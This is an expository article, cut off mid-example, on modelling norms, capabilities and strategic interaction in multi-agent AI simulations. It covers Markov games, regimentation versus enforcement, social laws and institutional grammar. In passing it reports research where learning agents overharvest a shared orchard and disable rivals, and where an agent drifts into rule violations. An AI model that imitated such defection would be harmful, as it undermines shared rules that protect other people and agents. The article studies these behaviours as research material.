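# Normative environment modelling for multi-agent AI: norms, capabilities and strategic interaction in simulation

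## What are norms, capabilities and strategic interaction in a simulated environment?

Normative environment modelling means building simulated worlds in which several agents act under shared rules. An agent here is a program or simulated person that observes a world and chooses actions in it. Such a model covers what each agent can do, what the community's rules allow, and how agents with their own goals respond to one another. Researchers build these models to find out how rules take hold in a group, how a newcomer can learn them, and which ways of enforcing them still work when agents pursue their own interests.

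The practical reason for the work is that AI agents increasingly share surroundings. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers buildings, where agents from different vendors will control heat, money and safety around the same occupants. He criticises the usual approach of making each agent safe in isolation because it does not account for the harm that individually safe agents can do together.

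### The orchard

A small simulated orchard can illustrate norms, capabilities and strategic interaction. A few agents move around a grid and pick apples, and each apple is worth one point to the agent that picks it. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, but a patch with no apples left stays bare. The community's one rule is to leave the last apple in every patch.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a software version of this orchard called the commons game, built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the apples are in separate patches. A group can keep harvesting forever if every agent leaves the last apple in each patch, but the software doesn't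 force them to.

The *state* is a full description of the orchard at one moment, including where each agent stands and which apples remain. An *action* is a single move, such as a step, a turn or a pick. A *reward* is the number an agent receives after a move, here one point for an apple. Agents usually see only part of the state. In HarvestPatch, each agent sees a 15-by-15 window centred on its position. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed.

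Researchers write all this down as a *Markov game*, a model of several agents that act in a shared state, each with its own reward. Its parts are:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a set of states S;
- for each agent i, a set of actions A_i;
- a transition function T, which takes the present state and everybody's actions and gives the probability of each possible next state;
- for each agent i, a reward function R_i.

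Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and an observation function, which determines what each agent sees. "Markov" refers to the transition function, in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and actions, and on earlier history only through them.

An agent can find a good policy through *reinforcement learning* or *planning*. In reinforcement learning, it starts with more or less random moves and adjusts them by trial and error, according to the rewards that follow. The agents in the commons game each learn separately in this way. In planning, the agent already has a model of how the world responds and uses it to look ahead before moving. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses planning agents in an orchard with a river that needs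 cleaning and coloured territories on the ground.

### What goes wrong if one of the three is missing

A *capability* is what an agent is able to do in a given state, whether or not anyone allows it. In the commons game, agents can walk, pick apples and fire a "time-out beam" that takes another agent out of the game for 25 steps. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. A group without the beam harvested much less sustainably than one in which every agent had it. The apples and the reward for picking them were the same each time, so a model that specified only resources, rewards and rules would have missed these differences.

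Capabilities also limit which rules make sense. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) write that any system of laws "must assume certain capabilities", and they design traffic laws for robots on a grid. For robots that cannot sense one another, their law sends every robot along the same fixed, snaking route through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but one may have to tour the entire grid to reach a nearby cell. If each robot can sense others one cell away, a law of one-way lanes and first-come priority at junctions lets it travel close to the shortest path. The orchard rule also depends on perception, since an agent has to be able to see that an apple is the last one.

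A *norm* is a shared standard that sorts behaviour into compliant and violating. Norms can be *prohibitions* (do not pick the last apple), *obligations*, often with a deadline (if the river is more than 30% polluted, the cleaner must clean it within 20 steps), or *permissions* (anyone may pick in the middle patch). In a model without norms, restraint is indistinguishable from incompetence, because an agent that walks past the last apple simply scores lower than one that eats it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, the coloured territory borders have no physical effect, so an agent that crosses one to pick apples is trespassing only because a norm forbids it.

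The beam in the commons game raises the same problem. Hitting an agent that has just stripped a patch could be a *sanction*, a penalty or public mark that others place on an agent for a violation. Hitting an agent that is merely in the way is closer to robbery. The game contains no rule, so nothing in it distinguishes the two, and Perolat and colleagues count both as a loss of peace.

*Strategic interaction* means that the result of one agent's choice depends on what the others choose, and that the others adapt. In the commons game, an agent learning alone in the orchard harvested sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. A group of such agents, each learning for itself, did well for about 900 episodes (runs of the game, after each of which the orchard resets), mostly because they were bad at picking apples. Then they became so good at it that, at the worst point, they stripped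 the trees about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Harvests improved after about episode 1,500, by which time agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer pickers at any moment.

An agent that spares an apple bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit and a neighbour may eat the apple anyway. Researchers call this a *mixed-motive setting*, in which the agents gain from cooperating but each does better for itself by defecting. Perolat and colleagues describe their model as reductionist, and a dozen small learning programs are weak evidence about real fisheries. They are better evidence that tests on single agents can mislead, since the same learning method kept the orchard alive in one case and ruined it in the other. The trees still have apples early in an episode that ends in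 collapse, so researchers use *longitudinal safety metrics*, which measure safety over a whole run.

### Regimentation or enforcement

The simulation can implement the rule about the last apple in two ways. Under *regimentation*, the programmer makes it impossible for any agent to pick the last apple in a patch. Under *enforcement*, an agent can still pick it, but somebody detects the violation and responds.

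Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006) write in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* that, to the agent, a regimented norm "is just a fact". Regimentation in effect turns a norm into a limit on capability, and they even doubt that it makes sense to speak of norms where violations are impossible. Their example is chess. A chess program accepts no illegal moves. If the pieces instead move freely and an automatic referee catches every foul, the rules are the same but the game is different, because a player can make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent or to signal something. The game changes again with a human referee who sometimes misses fouls, because a player who keeps to the rules when nobody is checking earns some trust.

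Enforcing a norm requires further norms. Grossi and colleagues distinguish check norms, which oblige somebody to look for violations, from reaction norms, which oblige somebody to respond to them. In the orchard, a check norm might require a warden to inspect every patch once every ten steps, and a reaction norm might require the warden to suspend any agent that stripped one. But the warden can neglect these duties, so wardens need enforceable norms too, and so do those who enforce them, until a level where violation is either impossible or unpunished. Grossi and colleagues thought one level was enough for software institutions, because the designer writes the enforcer's program and can rely on it. They concede in a footnote that this assumption would no longer hold if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers. A language model acting as warden comes close to that case, because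 no designer explicitly programmed its judgements.

A single authority can enforce norms, but so can a subset of agents with the power to police the rest, or agents that hold themselves to the norms (*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, 2024).

A designer may leave violations possible because there is no way to build a hard barrier, or because the rule is sometimes wrong for the occasion. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Prevention can also be more burdensome than the violations. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that rules out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while each customer opens the parcel.

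The orchard still looks like a good case for regimentation. A stripped patch does not regrow during the run, so a sanction comes too late to save it and helps only by deterring the next offender. Ghoroghi also argues, in the case of buildings, that a fine influences an agent only if the agent values what the institution controls, whereas a physical check between the decision and the machinery stops a forbidden command outright. He grants that such a checker is also a model and makes mistakes.

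Designers can also be wrong about what they have made impossible. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) gives an example from the online game EverQuest. Its publisher, Sony, meant a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable and gave it an enormous amount of health. Sony stepped in to save it from one attempt, but some 170 to 180 players later killed it in about three hours. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the others, which seems sensible.

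### Who makes the rule

A designer can write norms before a simulation starts, or norms can emerge from the agents' interactions. Boella and colleagues call the top-down view of norms legalistic and the bottom-up view interactionist. They note that the infrastructure cannot enforce emergent norms, but that blame and exclusion by peers are often enough. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, add a hybrid, in which the system starts with written norms and the agents develop them further. Emergent norms can adapt to conditions that no designer foresaw, but they can also turn out inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on the starting conditions. For example, the agents that start beside the orchard's richest patch may come to treat it as theirs, and the rest may go along with that.

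A pattern of behaviour can be mistaken for an emergent norm. The lone agent with the beam held its territory by force, and nothing in the experiment points to a standard that the others shared. Whether the territory counts as a norm depends on the definition, and Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, found no consistent one in the literature. They distil the literature's definitions into a behavioural rule that the majority of a population considers valid, which would exclude the beam-holder's territory. Balke, Cranefield and colleagues, in *Simulation and NorMAS*, use a looser definition, behavioural regularities that guide agents' decisions, though they too usually expect norms to involve mutual expectations and some form of punishment.

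An agent that joins a community late needs *normative competence*, the ability to work out the community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to act on them. Current AI systems are poor at this. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a group that silently refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke a hidden rule. Agents with only a memory of past rounds largely failed to learn the rule, even when a frontier model powered them. Agents that have normative competence can also become less compliant. *Normative drift* is a change over time in how far agents comply, caused by the population and conditions around them. In the long simulation *Emergence World* (2026), an agent with a clean record among cooperative peers committed violations once it lived alongside an arsonist.

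### Where the approach comes from

The 1990s work on social laws began with robots sharing a building. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and a longer 1995 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the prospect of a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with a different programmer because no one person could program them all. Robots that negotiated every encounter would do little else, but a convention such as "keep to the right" prevents most encounters. The theory assumed that agents would obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that it had neglected whether laws are stable, and that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

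A second tradition grew out of deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Computer scientists combined it with agent programming and called the result normative multi-agent systems. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give a typical rule, which obliges an agent to pay a fee if it enters a park and is written in a notation that a program can process directly. Social scientists, meanwhile, gave simple agents hand-written rules and observed what the population settled into. In Robert Axelrod's work of the 1980s, behaviours spread by inheritance from parents to offspring, and Hollander and Wu cite him for the idea of a meta-norm, a norm about norms.

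Learning agents came next, as in the commons game of 2017. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan combined several of these ideas in the *norm-augmented Markov game*, a Markov game plus norms, each agent's beliefs about the norms, and penalties for violating them.

Since about 2023 many of the agents have been language models, and their norms often sit in a written prompt or in the model's training. This saves researchers a good deal of work, because older systems, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out, needed people to translate every norm into logic by hand. But designers can no longer prove, as they could with formal rules, that obedient agents will never reach certain bad states, since nobody can pin down, as Bădică and colleagues observe, what "harm" or "privacy" means inside a language model. Ghoroghi is more critical, arguing that the new work is rebuilding parts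 of the old theory largely without drawing on it, and still lacks its results on incentives and its impossibility theorems.

The field has no agreed name. Work appears under normative multi-agent systems, norm-governed simulation, norm-augmented Markov games and, more recently, institutional design or governance for AI agents. Hollander and Wu call it "normative computing". "Normative environment modelling" describes what these have in common and is not the name of a school of thought. Terms also vary in meaning across this work. For example, Hollander and Wu count rewards for good conduct as sanctions, while Grossi and colleagues use the word for the response to a violation.

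## How does a formal model separate what agents can do from what they may do?

A plain Markov game gives each agent a set of actions and a reward but does not represent rules. To turn it into a normative model, the modeller lets the available actions vary with the agent and the state, which captures capability, and adds functions that label behaviour as compliant or violating, which capture norms.

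For example, agents A and B take apples from a store of four. In each turn A can take up to two apples and B at most one, say because B has a smaller basket. Each apple is worth one point to whoever takes it. The community's norm is that nobody may take more than one apple per turn.

### Capabilities

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, define L_i(s) as the set of actions available to agent i in state s. With four apples in the store, agent A can take up to two and agent B up to one, so L_A is {0, 1, 2} and L_B is {0, 1}. When only one apple remains, L_A shrinks to {0, 1} and A can take no more than B, though nobody has issued a new rule.

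Huang and colleagues require that this set is never empty, so an agent can always do something, even if its only action is to do nothing. They also require that an agent has the same available actions in any two states it cannot tell apart. An agent therefore always knows which actions are available to it, even if it can observe little else. This is convenient but not very realistic, since a robot may have to push a door to find out that it is locked.

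An agent's capabilities also include what it can perceive. In *Spatially Distributed Normative Objects*, Okuyama, Bordini and da Rocha Costa have designers first list the physical actions of each type of agent, then choose the size of the grid to suit them, then decide what agents can sense, and only then add norms. The norms hold in particular zones, such as a library, and the designer can post them there as signs. An agent has to consider such a norm only if it has the relevant role, stands in the zone and has perceived the sign. In most other models, an agent that broke the norm without perceiving the sign would still be a violator.

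### Norms as labels on histories

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history (the states so far and the agent's own actions in them) and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The apple store has six possible combinations of moves in the first turn, which the norm labels as follows.

| A takes | B takes | Apples left | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
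| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two apples are left whether each agent takes one or A takes two and B takes none. Only the second case is a violation. A norm defined only on the state of the store could not distinguish the two cases, so the definition uses histories.

A *prohibition* in this model has two parts, a set of actions and a forbidden effect. An agent violates it by taking one of the actions and bringing about the effect. For example, the actions might be moves into a neighbouring cell, and the forbidden effect might be standing in a cell that holds apples and lies in somebody else's territory. All other moves are allowed, including moves into cells in somebody else's territory that hold no apples.

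An *obligation* has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. In the orchard, the cleaner's obligation is triggered when an agent has the cleaner's appearance and the river is more than 30% polluted. That agent must then clean the river within 20 steps. The label stays at 0 before the deadline, so an idle cleaner beside a dirty river is compliant at step 5 and in violation once the 20 steps have passed, although the scene may look exactly the same.

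Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that the distinction between prohibitions and obligations is not fundamental, because one can rewrite either as the other. Their model has no separate form for permissions; anything that no norm labels 1 is permitted.

Norms that require or forbid things rely on facts that some other convention has to supply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to learning agents, follows deontic logic in calling these norms *regulative* and separating them from *constitutive* norms, which define what counts as what. For example, belonging to B is not a physical property of a blue cell, so a constitutive norm has to make the cell count as B's property. The prohibition on taking apples there is a regulative norm, and it has no meaning until the constitutive norm is in place.

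The definition does not require a norm to be useful. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms for their orchard, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, from a small vocabulary of conditions. Some are sensible, such as leaving an apple alone when there are few other apples around it, but one forbids an agent to move while facing east. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for newcomers to a community, deliberately uses arbitrary norms. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, as opposed to a physical constraint.

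The same 0-or-1 form works for language models. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents read their norms in ordinary English in their prompts, and a function labels each agent's whole transcript 0 or 1. The paper assumes such a function exists. For the apple norm it would take a few lines of code, but for a norm such as "do not mislead the other traders", someone or something has to judge each transcript.

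### Beliefs and costs

Labels alone do not change what agents do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-augmented Markov game therefore adds to the Markov game and its set of possible norms each agent's beliefs about which norms are in force and its cost C_i(ν) for violating norm ν.

An agent that believes a norm is in force expects the whole group to comply with it at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a tolerated rate of violation. Because the belief is a prediction about behaviour, a norm can be in force without anyone having written it down, and a written rule that everybody ignores is not in force. The cost represents how strongly the agent is motivated from within to comply, not a fine that somebody else imposes.

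Together these give the norm-augmented reward. Written norm by norm, it is

R′_i = R_i(s, a_i, s′) − Σ P_i(ν) · C_i(ν) · ν(h)

where s is the present state, a_i the agent's action, s′ the next state and h the agent's history including this step. The sum runs over all the candidate norms. P_i(ν) is the agent's current belief, between 0 and 1, that the norm is in force. A norm that the agent has not just violated contributes nothing, because its label is 0. A violated norm subtracts its cost in proportion to how firmly the agent believes in it.

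Suppose that breaking the apple norm lowers A's utility by 3. If A believes the norm exists with probability 0.5, taking two apples is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and taking one is worth 1, so A takes one. If the probability is only 0.2, taking two is worth 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so A takes two. A prefers two apples whenever the probability is below one third. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, an apple is also worth 1, but breaking a prohibition lowers utility by only 1. With those values, A would be indifferent between one apple and two even if it were certain that the norm existed.

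Under this formula, an agent may violate a norm because it doubts that the norm exists or because it does not care enough about it. Evidence can resolve the doubt, but an agent that does not care needs different incentives. When the costs of violation are high enough and the agents' beliefs have converged, compliance can sustain itself, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call a normative equilibrium.

### The apple store under regimentation and under enforcement

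Regimentation removes the option of taking two apples. A's set of actions becomes {0, 1}, the last two rows of the table disappear, and the norm's label is 0 for every history that can still occur. A's beliefs and the payoff it would lose by violating the norm no longer matter. Enforcement leaves the set of actions unchanged, so all six rows remain possible and the outcome depends on both. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the wider question of how a designer can ensure that agents comply, and distinguishes the possible answers in game-theoretic terms.

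Suppose B wants two apples and plans to take one now and one in the next turn. Without a norm, A can take two in the first turn, which leaves a single apple for both of them to go after. Under regimentation, the agents can remove at most two apples in the first turn, so at least two remain and B can be sure of its second apple. Under enforcement, A can still take two, so B's plan depends on whether A is motivated to comply.

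The modeller can write the regimented version by deleting the action from L_A, or by leaving L_A unchanged and putting a filter between the agent's choice and the world. Huang and colleagues use a filter. In their model, a separate function lists the combinations of moves that the norms disallow in each state, and the combined system drops those transitions. The filter seems the better design because the community can lift the norm without anyone rebuilding the world, and because the filter can log that A tried to take two apples, whereas deleting the action leaves no record of the attempt.

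The norm-augmented reward does not cover enforcement by others, because its penalty comes from within the agent. Suppose a warden notices half of all violations and fines the offender one point. This lowers the expected value of taking two apples by 0.5. For A, whose belief in the norm is a weak 0.2, the value falls from 1.4 to 0.9, so A now takes one apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran their experiments without sanctions, but they list ways to add them: as a basic action like the time-out beam, as a learned policy, or as a further norm that obliges agents to punish violators, which is number 68 on their list of candidates. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents can report one another, and a report can lead to the offender's removal, after which it earns nothing for the rest of the run.

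Regimentation suits prohibitions better than obligations. Removing actions can prevent an outcome, but it can bring one about only if the agent is still able to achieve it. To regiment the cleaner's duty, a filter would have to block everything except progress towards the river once time runs short. If the cleaner is 12 steps away, the filter must start blocking no later than eight steps after the trigger. No filter can get the cleaner there in time from 25 steps away, so the label will turn to 1 whatever the agent does. Under the definition of a norm, an agent that could not comply still counts as violating it. To excuse such an agent, a modeller has to include its distance from the river in the trigger.

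### Why B's perfect record is worthless as evidence

B's column in the table of labels contains only zeros because B cannot break the norm. Its record would be the same whether it respected the norm, rejected it or did not know about it.

The rule that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents use to learn norms by watching others makes this exact. An observer assumes that agents choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose higher-value actions more often. In a single turn with no norm, A's three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and A takes one apple about 24% of the time. If A knows that the norm holds, and A's violation cost is still 3, the options are worth 0, 1 and −1, and A takes one apple about 67% of the time. An observer is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to see A take one apple if the norm exists.

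Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan start their learners with a belief of 5% in each candidate norm and, in two of their four experiments, have them comply once the belief reaches 95%. If the store refills after every turn, an observer needs to see A take a single apple six times to move from 5% to 95%. B takes one apple about 73% of the time with or without the norm, so its obedience is no evidence of the norm. An observer who sees only B's turns will stay at 5% however many there are. In a longer game B's choices might give an indirect hint, for instance if B leaves apples for later because it counts on A's restraint.

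Under regimentation, A cannot take two apples either. Its compliance is then as uninformative as B's, so a newcomer who watches them cannot learn that the community has a norm.

In the orchard, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made a related mistake, which they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". It inferred a nonexistent norm that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. Others cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody ever moved under those conditions.

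A newcomer's capabilities also limit what it can find out. Huang and colleagues describe producers who serve customers under one of two norms, either in a fixed rotation or in order of arrival. When every customer keeps asking the same producer for the same goods, the two norms can lead to the same sequence of deliveries, and a new customer can never tell which one is in force. If the customer can also cancel a request and make it again, it can find out, because doing so changes its place in a queue but not in a rotation.

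Compliance rates can mislead when they include agents that cannot break the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's test for whether a norm is in force counts every agent at every step. Suppose a group has one A, which breaks the norm by taking two apples every turn, and nine Bs, which cannot break it. Then 90% of all moves comply. With a tolerated violation rate of 10%, the norm would count as in force, although the only agent able to break it always does. It would be safer to count only the moves at which an agent could have broken the norm, which is possible only if the model records capabilities separately from norms.

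### Social laws

The oldest formalism of this kind is the social law of Shoham and Tennenholtz. A law is a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the condition under which the law forbids it. "Never take the last apple" would pair the action "take one" with the condition "one apple is left". The transition function takes the state, the action and the law in force, and returns the set of states that can follow. For a forbidden action, it returns the empty set. In effect, the law regiments the agents by making violations impossible. Once the designer has fixed the law, the rest of the model is an ordinary multi-agent system in which the law no longer appears.

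A stricter law helps the agents it binds by making the world easier to predict. If B takes one apple in the first turn and no law applies, three, two or one may be left. Under the one-apple law, only three or two may be left. But a stricter law also leaves each agent fewer moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz look for a balance, which they call a *useful* law. The designer chooses a set of states that agents may want to reach or start from, and a law is useful if an agent can always get from any of these states to any other by a legal plan, whatever the others do.

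The apple store example shows two limits of the formalism. First, it assumes that all agents have the same available actions, which is untrue of A and B. Shoham and Tennenholtz call this having "the same hardware" and say that their results do not depend on it. Second, it assumes that everyone obeys. This assumption is harder to drop, and according to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), researchers have been trying to relax it ever since.

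### Logics of ability

*Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) expresses social laws in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). A formula built with ATL's central operator is true when a group of agents has a strategy that brings about some result whatever everyone else does. For example, the formula "B can make sure of getting two apples" is false in the apple store without a norm and true once the norm is regimented, so checking the same formula before and after shows what a law achieves. Van der Hoek and colleagues use the logic to ask whether a given law achieves its purpose, whether any law could, and how to construct one.

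ATL describes precisely what agents and groups of agents can do. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* mentions a later version that deals with what agents know and another, Co-ATL, that restricts the joint actions of a coalition instead of the actions of its members. Co-ATL could express the rule "A and B together may take at most two apples", under which either agent may take two if the other takes none. Basic ATL has no terms for how likely a violation is or how much an agent gains by it, so it cannot represent degrees of temptation.

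### Norms with a memory

A social law forbids the same actions every time a given state recurs. Huang and colleagues show that such a law is sometimes not enough. Suppose a producer makes one item at a time and two customers always want it. If a fixed norm forbids serving one customer, that customer never gets an item. If it forbids serving neither, nothing guarantees that both get served. Taking turns solves the problem, but it requires a record of whose turn it is.

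Huang and colleagues therefore add a *normative state*, a memory that changes as the world changes and determines which joint actions the norms currently disallow. Their example is a society with different norms in peacetime and wartime. Their norms are hard constraints. They suggest that giving each agent a cost for each joint action could make the norms soft, but leave this to future work.

The greater expressive power makes good norms harder to find. Such difficulty is usually measured by how computing time grows with the size of the problem. No known method solves every case of an *NP-complete* problem in time polynomial in its size. For an *EXPTIME-complete* problem no such method can exist, and *PSPACE-complete* problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) adds a result for norms that a computer derives from records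 of behaviour, where the norm must classify every recorded run correctly.

| Problem | Worst-case difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed social law that lets every agent reach its goals | NP-complete | Shoham and Tennenholtz |
| Find norms with a memory that achieve a stated objective | EXPTIME-complete | Huang and colleagues |
| Find a norm that fits recorded behaviour | NP-complete | *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* |
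| Decide whether a newcomer will recognise the norms however it behaves | polynomial | Huang and colleagues |
| Decide whether a newcomer has some way to recognise them | PSPACE-complete | Huang and colleagues |

These results are less discouraging than they look. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a designer has to find a law only once, before the system starts, and can take time over it. They also find special cases with polynomial-time solutions, such as modular agents, whose state breaks down into a few components like position and arm angle, each subject to only a few laws. They devised their own traffic laws by hand, without a search. The more serious obstacle is probably the size of the system, which Huang and colleagues measure by the number of states of the whole system. That number multiplies with every agent added.

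### Hard constraints on what everyone does together

Regulated industries often treat rules as limits on what a firm may do at all. In *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, Dong (2025) builds a model with this view of rules for reinsurance, the insurance that insurance companies buy. The model is called the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP). Its agents are language models with separate jobs, such as reading contracts, setting prices and checking capital. Simulators of catastrophes and of the firm's finances determine what happens next.

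The norms and regulations together define a *feasible set* F of (state, joint action) pairs. The model requires that every pair that occurs lies in F with probability 1. Dong proves that any set of policies will meet this requirement if we replace each infeasible joint action with the closest feasible one and change nothing else. In the apple store, "A takes two, B takes one" would become "each takes one".

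More than one permitted joint action can be "closest", however. Suppose the norm is instead that A and B together may take at most two apples. If A reaches for two and B for one, they are one apple over the limit, and cutting A down to one apple is as close as cutting B down to none. Dong's proof assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties. That rule is itself a norm about allocation, since it decides which agent gets less, and a designer could easily set it without noticing. The method also requires a search through joint actions. There are only six in the apple store, but ten agents like A would have 3^10, or 59,049.

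Dong's reward function also penalises norm violations, which is odd if violations have a probability of zero. The experiments suggest why the penalty might still be needed. In tests on 500 synthetic reinsurance contracts, the agents that check capital, portfolio and governance applied the constraints. In a typical exchange, the capital agent objects that a price would push the firm below its solvency threshold, and the pricing agent revises its offer. When Dong switched off the governance and human-oversight agents, errors in reading contract clauses rose from 0.10 to 0.16, the fraction of contracts sent to a human rose from 0.18 to 0.27, and the system occasionally broke capital or portfolio limits. So the definition describes a regimented system, with compliance guaranteed at probability 1, but the software is an enforced one that relies on language models to apply the norms and lacks that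 guarantee.

### Rules with an "or else"

Political science already had a notation for rules in *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995). The paper treats institutions as lasting regularities in human action, structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. Its grammar breaks an institutional statement into up to five parts: who it applies to; whether they must, must not or may do something; the action or outcome; the conditions; and the sanction for breaking the rule, called the "or else".

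A complete statement for the apple store would be "Agents must not take more than one apple in any turn, or else they miss the next turn." This is a *rule*. Without the "or else" it is a *norm*, and without "must not" as well it is a *shared strategy*, "agents take one apple in each turn". For the "or else" to count, the community must have decided on the consequence in advance, and another rule or norm must make somebody responsible for carrying it out, so a threat that somebody happens to make is not enough.

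By this classification, the prohibitions and obligations in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model are norms, not rules. They have an addressee, a "must" or "must not", an action and conditions, but the consequence is a private loss of utility for each agent. B's habit of taking one apple is a regularity fully explained by the physical world. The grammar only sorts sentences, so a simulation still needs a program that checks the conditions and applies the consequences.

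Software designers use similar templates. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists seven properties of a norm, including an expiry condition and rewards for compliance. The grammar has no separate slot for either. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole institution as a "governance graph" that sets out who can act, what others can observe and which actions carry costs.

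In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a language model is prompted to write each norm as a record with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a path for enforcement and a path for appeal. The prompt lists the actions that exist in the simulated world and what agents can observe there, and it specifies that the norm must be concrete enough for another agent to apply. The model therefore starts from the agents' capabilities. Otherwise it could easily produce a well-phrased rule that no agent can follow or check.

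### When norms conflict

Suppose the cleaner can reach the river only by crossing land that a norm forbids it to enter. If norms are hard constraints, such a conflict can leave an agent with no legal move. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a law may even forbid doing nothing. Formal models exclude the case where no legal move remains by assumption. Huang and colleagues require that norms never rule out every joint action, and Dong's result on stable outcomes assumes a non-empty feasible set.

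An agent in the norm-augmented game resolves a conflict between norms by committing whichever violation loses it less reward in total. This method resolves every conflict, but the result depends on numbers that a designer may have chosen for other reasons. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1 and fulfilling an obligation gives a reward of 1, so a single forbidden step on the way to the river cancels the reward for cleaning it. Their agents also fulfil obligations in the order they arise, so one with a short deadline can lapse while the agent works on an older one that could have waited.

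Logic-based models can also let one norm make an exception to another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses such *defeasible* norms. An obligation is defeated when another norm permits the agent not to fulfil it under some condition, and the agent's knowledge base (its store of facts and rules) implies that the condition holds. For example, the cleaner must clean the river, but may leave it if another cleaner is already at work. An explicit permission can therefore override an obligation, which the mere absence of a prohibition cannot do. However, somebody has to foresee the exception and write it down.

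Under the thesis's definition, an agent violates an obligation if the knowledge base does not imply that the agent did what it had to do, and violates a prohibition if the knowledge base implies that the agent did what it must not. Missing information therefore counts against an agent under an obligation and in favour of an agent under a prohibition. If the sensor at the river fails, a cleaner who did the work is in violation, but a trespasser whom nobody saw is not.

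### Duties that arise only after a violation

Some norms apply only when an agent has already broken another one. In "Take no more than one apple, and if you do take two, put one back", the second norm is of this kind. Logicians call it a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, and van der Torre and Tan describe the paradoxes it causes in deontic logic as notorious. Logics of obligation traditionally describe what happens in an ideal world, where the agent never takes two apples, so they offer no guidance on what it should do once it has. Simply combining the two norms can seem to imply that the agent ought to take two apples and put one back. Van der Torre and Tan analyse the paradoxes by splitting the reasoning into two phases, with different rules of inference in each.

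A model that labels histories avoids much of this difficulty because the violation is part of the history. The duty to put an apple back is an ordinary obligation. Its trigger is that the agent took two apples, its required result is that one of them is back in the store, and its deadline is the next turn. This duty needs its own penalty, because A has already lost 3 points for taking two apples and cannot recover them by putting one back. Putting an apple back loses A one point, so A will keep both unless the penalty for ignoring the second duty is larger than that.

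Under regimentation, the duty to return the extra apple never applies because its trigger cannot occur, so a designer will be tempted to leave it out. If the barrier then fails and A ends up with two apples, the model has no norm requiring A to return one or anyone else to ask for it.

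## When does it pay an agent to follow a norm?

Agents can still break an enforced norm, so an agent with its own goals will compare what it gains by breaking the norm with what it loses. The gain depends on what the other agents do, so the comparison is a problem in game theory.

In a simple example, two harvesters share a patch. Each turn, each one either restrains itself, as the norm requires, or overharvests. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 points. If both overharvest, each gets 1. If only one overharvests, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

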